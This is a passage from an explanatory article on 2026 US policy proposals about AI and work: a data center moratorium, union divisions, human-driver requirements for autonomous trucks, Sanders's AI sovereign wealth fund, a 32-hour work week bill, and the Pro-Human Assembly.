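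One of those laws would also have to state explicitly that the moratorium is over. The condition on jobs is the hardest to interpret. If it means that nobody may lose a job to AI, no law could ensure that, and the moratorium might never end. If it only means that Congress must adopt some policy with that aim, a modest retraining program might be enough.

A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions. Their value would be as bargaining power, because the moratorium, much like a strike, would withhold something AI companies badly need until they accepted terms. But existing data centers would keep running, and companies could keep improving the software on them, so the halt itself would do little to protect a worker whose job AI can already do.

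#### Lost investment and the race with China

Opponents argue that a halt would destroy investment and jobs. Private spending on data-center construction was running at about $50 billion a year in April 2026, or 2.3% of all American construction spending, according to Bloomberg Law. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services". Sanders answers that going ahead without a plan could put far more people out of work. He may be right, but construction workers would lose work at once, while the benefit to everyone else would depend on what Congress did during the halt.

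The objection about China is harder to answer. In September the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). The bill's backers reply that it would also ban exports of AI chips and computers to countries without comparable laws. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders presents this ban as a way to stop a global race.

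The export ban would slow China only to the extent that it relies on American hardware, and China makes its own AI chips. The ban would also affect allies, since few if any countries have laws as strict as those the bill describes. In his announcement, Sanders quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in favor of slowing down, but both said they would support it if other countries slowed down too. The bill sets no such condition on the American halt. Sanders has separately called for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, which would be a better answer to Johnson if both countries kept to it.

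#### The bill's chances in Congress

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June 2026 with nine Democratic cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill's prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers. Two weeks after the election, a group of House Democrats and newly elected members urged Congress to pass it, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

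The Republican senator Josh Hawley has also called for a moratorium. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) quotes Sanders telling Democrats there were "no more excuses". It also quotes the economist Matt Hasan, who agreed that households should not pay for the companies' infrastructure but called a national halt "a blunt and economically costly response". He proposed making developers pay the added cost of power instead.

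Democratic control does not guarantee passage. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump, who has championed data centers, could veto this one. Even a much narrower bill, which the House had passed to protect households from data centers' energy costs, failed in September when a Senate Democrat blocked it for not going far enough, CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill* (2026) reports.

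Much of the moratorium's support comes from people worried about electricity bills and pollution. Hawley has campaigned on electricity costs, and Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine made high energy prices her main argument in November. Congress could satisfy many of these supporters by making technology companies pay for their own power, but that would not help workers whom AI might replace.

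### The unions that want data centers built

Unions disagree about the moratorium because some of their members build data centers and others fear what the computers inside will do. In June 2026 Bloomberg Law reported these positions:

| Union or federation | Position on the moratorium |
|---|---|
| National Nurses United | Endorsed the bill |
| American Association of University Professors | Endorsed the bill |
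| Association of Flight Attendants | Nelson wants a slowdown, but the union had not formally endorsed the bill |
| American Federation of Teachers | Does not support it and defers to the AFL-CIO |
| AFL-CIO | Wants union labor to build data centers, with safeguards on AI at work |
| International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers | Told members to lobby against it |

Union officials estimate that data centers account for at least half of the hours worked by one electricians' local around Washington, D.C., and at least 40% of those worked by building-trades members around Columbus, Ohio (Levy, 2026, *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*). A boilermakers' local in Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years was assembling a class of more than 200. A federal halt to data center construction would therefore take away much of the work of some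 locals.

The building trades have also made agreements with AI companies. A week after the press conference, their umbrella organization, NABTU (2026), announced a project labor agreement for a data-center site in Michigan under its national agreement with OpenAI. A project labor agreement sets pay and conditions before construction begins. The moratorium bill would require one at every AI data center built after the halt, but these unions are already winning some without a moratorium.

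Mark McManus, the president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told Levy that if his union refused the work, "the data centers would still be getting built". Nonunion contractors could take its place, which is a good reason for one union not to boycott the industry but not an argument against a federal law that would stop every contractor at once. The electricians' objection that a ban would take work away from union members is more relevant to such a law.

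Construction unions helped defeat data-center bills in Illinois and Pennsylvania in 2026, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. Levy reports that they also worked against a statewide moratorium in Maine, which the governor vetoed. Democrats had to choose between construction workers and progressives on these bills, two groups whose support they usually count on.

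The AFL-CIO tried to keep both sides together at its June convention. Its resolution demanded that union members build data centers, that technology companies pay their share of energy and water costs, and that employers be more open about using AI in hiring. Nelson said the resolution fell short and called for all the unions to meet in one room. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that Chrissy Lynch, the president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, defended building "responsibly" because hospitals and universities need data centers too.

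Both sides are probably right about their own members. An electrician can earn good wages for years by building data centers that later help an employer replace office staff. The AFL-CIO cannot remove that conflict with better wording, but giving the public a share of AI's profits might ease it.

#### The Teamsters' demand for human drivers

The Teamsters want narrower laws that require a trained person in every self-driving truck and taxi. They supported a Texas bill requiring human operators as the company Aurora began running trucks with nobody on board. In Teamsters (2025), a regional union officer called the requirement "common sense". The union has also backed a similar bill in Maryland.

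This demand does not threaten construction jobs, and its effect on drivers is easy to understand. Opponents see it as job protection presented as safety, as *Embracing the future* argues in the Washington Examiner. Gus Bilirakis, a Republican congressman, argues that autonomous vehicles will save lives because human error causes most crashes. The rule should end once driverless trucks have proved safer without a person on board, unless its purpose is to save jobs. In that case it would have to continue, and customers would pay for drivers who had little to do.

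In February 2026 a House panel advanced a bill that would set national safety standards, replace state laws on autonomous vehicles and allow vehicles without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Unions opposed it. Congress has also been considering a bill on driverless trucks that would require a human operator on board in at least some cases, according to CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*.

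### Public ownership of half the AI companies

In June 2026 Sanders proposed a one-time tax that would require the largest AI companies to give half of their shares to a public fund. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI data centers, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics, according to the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them, so that the public would own a share of only the AI business.

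A seven-member commission would manage the fund and use its votes to block corporate decisions it considered harmful. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. One seat would go to a labor representative and another to an AI safety expert.

Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion, and the bill would pay out 5% of it each year. That is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of the roughly 340 million people in the country. Those checks would use up almost all of the payout, leaving very little at first for the health care, education and housing that the bill is also meant to fund.

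In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* (2026), Sanders was asked how much $1,000 would help if AI permanently changed the economy. He replied that public control was "the more important point". But the payments could weaken that control. The fund would own stock rather than cash, and fast-growing companies often pay small dividends or none. If the fund had to sell 5% of its shares every year to make the payments, the public's stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years.

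The commission might also be less independent than its name suggests. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, eleven days after Sanders released the bill, may let a president dismiss the commission's members and so gain great influence over every large AI company. Voters who don't trust billionaires with AI may not want one politician to have that much power over it either.

#### Would the fund prop up the companies?

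The World Socialist Web Site, which belongs to a small Trotskyist movement to Sanders's left, calls the plan a state bailout in *Bernie Sanders’ AI “sovereign wealth fund”* (2026), arguing that it would give Washington a stake in keeping AI share prices high. Sanders answers in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, that the companies would bear any losses. The bill also forbids using the fund's money to rescue them.

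Sanders is right that the government could not lose money it never paid for the shares. But the objection still has force, because a fall in share prices would shrink everyone's check. Congress could use other money for a rescue, or regulate the companies less strictly to protect the payments. The fund would also conflict with Sanders's proposal for a long moratorium on data centers, which would probably reduce the value of the stock.

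Analysts who spoke to The Center Square warned that the tax would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. To prevent this, the bill would tax a company that moves its headquarters overseas if its management stays in the United States or most of its shareholders remain the same. Founders could still start new companies elsewhere. A company with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, while one with $200 million would owe half its stock, so a growing firm would have a strong reason to stay just below $200 million.

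The World Socialist Web Site cites an Associated Press report that Altman met Sanders on 3 June and offered to promote the general idea of a public stake, objecting only to the 50% figure. Sanders told NPR that Altman "was not enthusiastic". Both accounts may be accurate, since the 50% stake Altman objected to is what gives the public its power under the bill. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, and no vote is known to have followed.

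### The 32-hour week

On 8 September 2026 Sanders and Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, announced they were reintroducing a bill to make 32 hours the standard work week. It would lower the weekly threshold for overtime pay from 40 hours to 32 over four years, by two hours each year, according to Walker (2026), *Bernie Sanders Reintroduces Bill to Make 32-Hour Workweek New Federal Standard*. Employers would also owe time-and-a-half after eight hours in a day and double pay after twelve. They could not cut anyone's weekly pay or benefits because of the change.

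People could still work more than 32 hours a week under the bill. A nursing home that now pays an aide $20 an hour for 40 hours, or $800 a week, would still owe $800 for 32 hours, which is $25 an hour. Hiring someone else at that rate for the other eight hours would bring the total to $1,000. Keeping the aide for all 40 hours, with time-and-a-half on the new rate after 32, would bring it to $1,100. Employers would thus have a reason to hire more people, but their labor costs for the same hours would rise by at least a quarter.

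AI may let an accounting office absorb that cost, but it does much less to speed up bathing and lifting patients. *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers* (Sataua, 2026) cites an estimate by the sociologist Juliet Schor that productivity gains from AI could let 35 million Americans, or 28% of the workforce, move to a 32-hour week within a decade. The bill would cover many more workers in less than five years. Where productivity had not caught up, employers would have to raise prices, accept lower profits or cut jobs.

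Backers reply that workers have already earned the shorter week. American workers are more than 400% more productive than in the 1940s, according to *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, yet the standard week has not changed since 1940. This is a strong argument that society as a whole produces enough to work less. But a nursing home cannot pay this year's wages out of profits that other companies made decades ago. Public funding for care, or more time for such employers to adopt the shorter week, would answer the objection better.

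The bill covers only workers who already have a federal right to overtime. Federal law exempts many salaried managers and professionals, as well as teachers, flight attendants and long-haul truck drivers. Unless Congress changed those exemptions, the bill would leave out the truckers Sanders worries about, the flight attendants Nelson represents and many of the office workers whose work AI can most easily do.

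Still, this proposal divides unions much less than the moratorium does. The AFL-CIO, the Service Employees International Union, and the auto workers', nurses', flight attendants' and food workers' unions all endorsed it. By December it had been before this Congress for only three months, and no vote on it is known.

### Sanders, Bannon and the Pro-Human Assembly

A week after the work-week announcement, Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, as did Steve Bannon, the nationalist strategist who once advised Trump in the White House. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, organized the event. Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie", according to Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*.

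The fullest list of speakers is in *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), a hostile account from the World Socialist Web Site. It names Shuler, Weingarten and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, along with the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Chip Roy. The article accuses Sanders and the union leaders of giving political legitimacy to the "fascist right" and forming a common platform with it. Union members threatened by Bannon's politics could reasonably object to their leaders associating with him, even if they want the same limits on AI.

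Curi's report does not support the charge that the speakers had a common platform. They mostly agreed that AI needed stronger safeguards, but not on what those should be. Bannon echoed Sanders's attacks on "oligarchs" but wanted to cut China off completely from American AI technology, while Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a pause with Xi Jinping. Neither account reports any Republican there supporting the public stake or the 32-hour week.

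The World Socialist Web Site also objects to the institute's funding from billionaires, including $10 million from Musk in 2015 and about $665 million in cryptocurrency from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin in 2021. Donors who give that much deserve scrutiny, though the institute now campaigns for limits that would bind Musk's own AI company. The AFL-CIO, Weingarten's union and the institute also signed a letter, published by the Economic Policy Institute, telling Congress it had "a responsibility to act now".

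Without Republican allies, Democrats cannot easily pass a bill over a filibuster or a veto. At the assembly, Sanders said that the following week he and Greg Casar, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, would introduce a ban on developing superintelligence. Bannon's supporters may find it easier to back such a ban than a law that strengthens unions or gives the government half of an industry.
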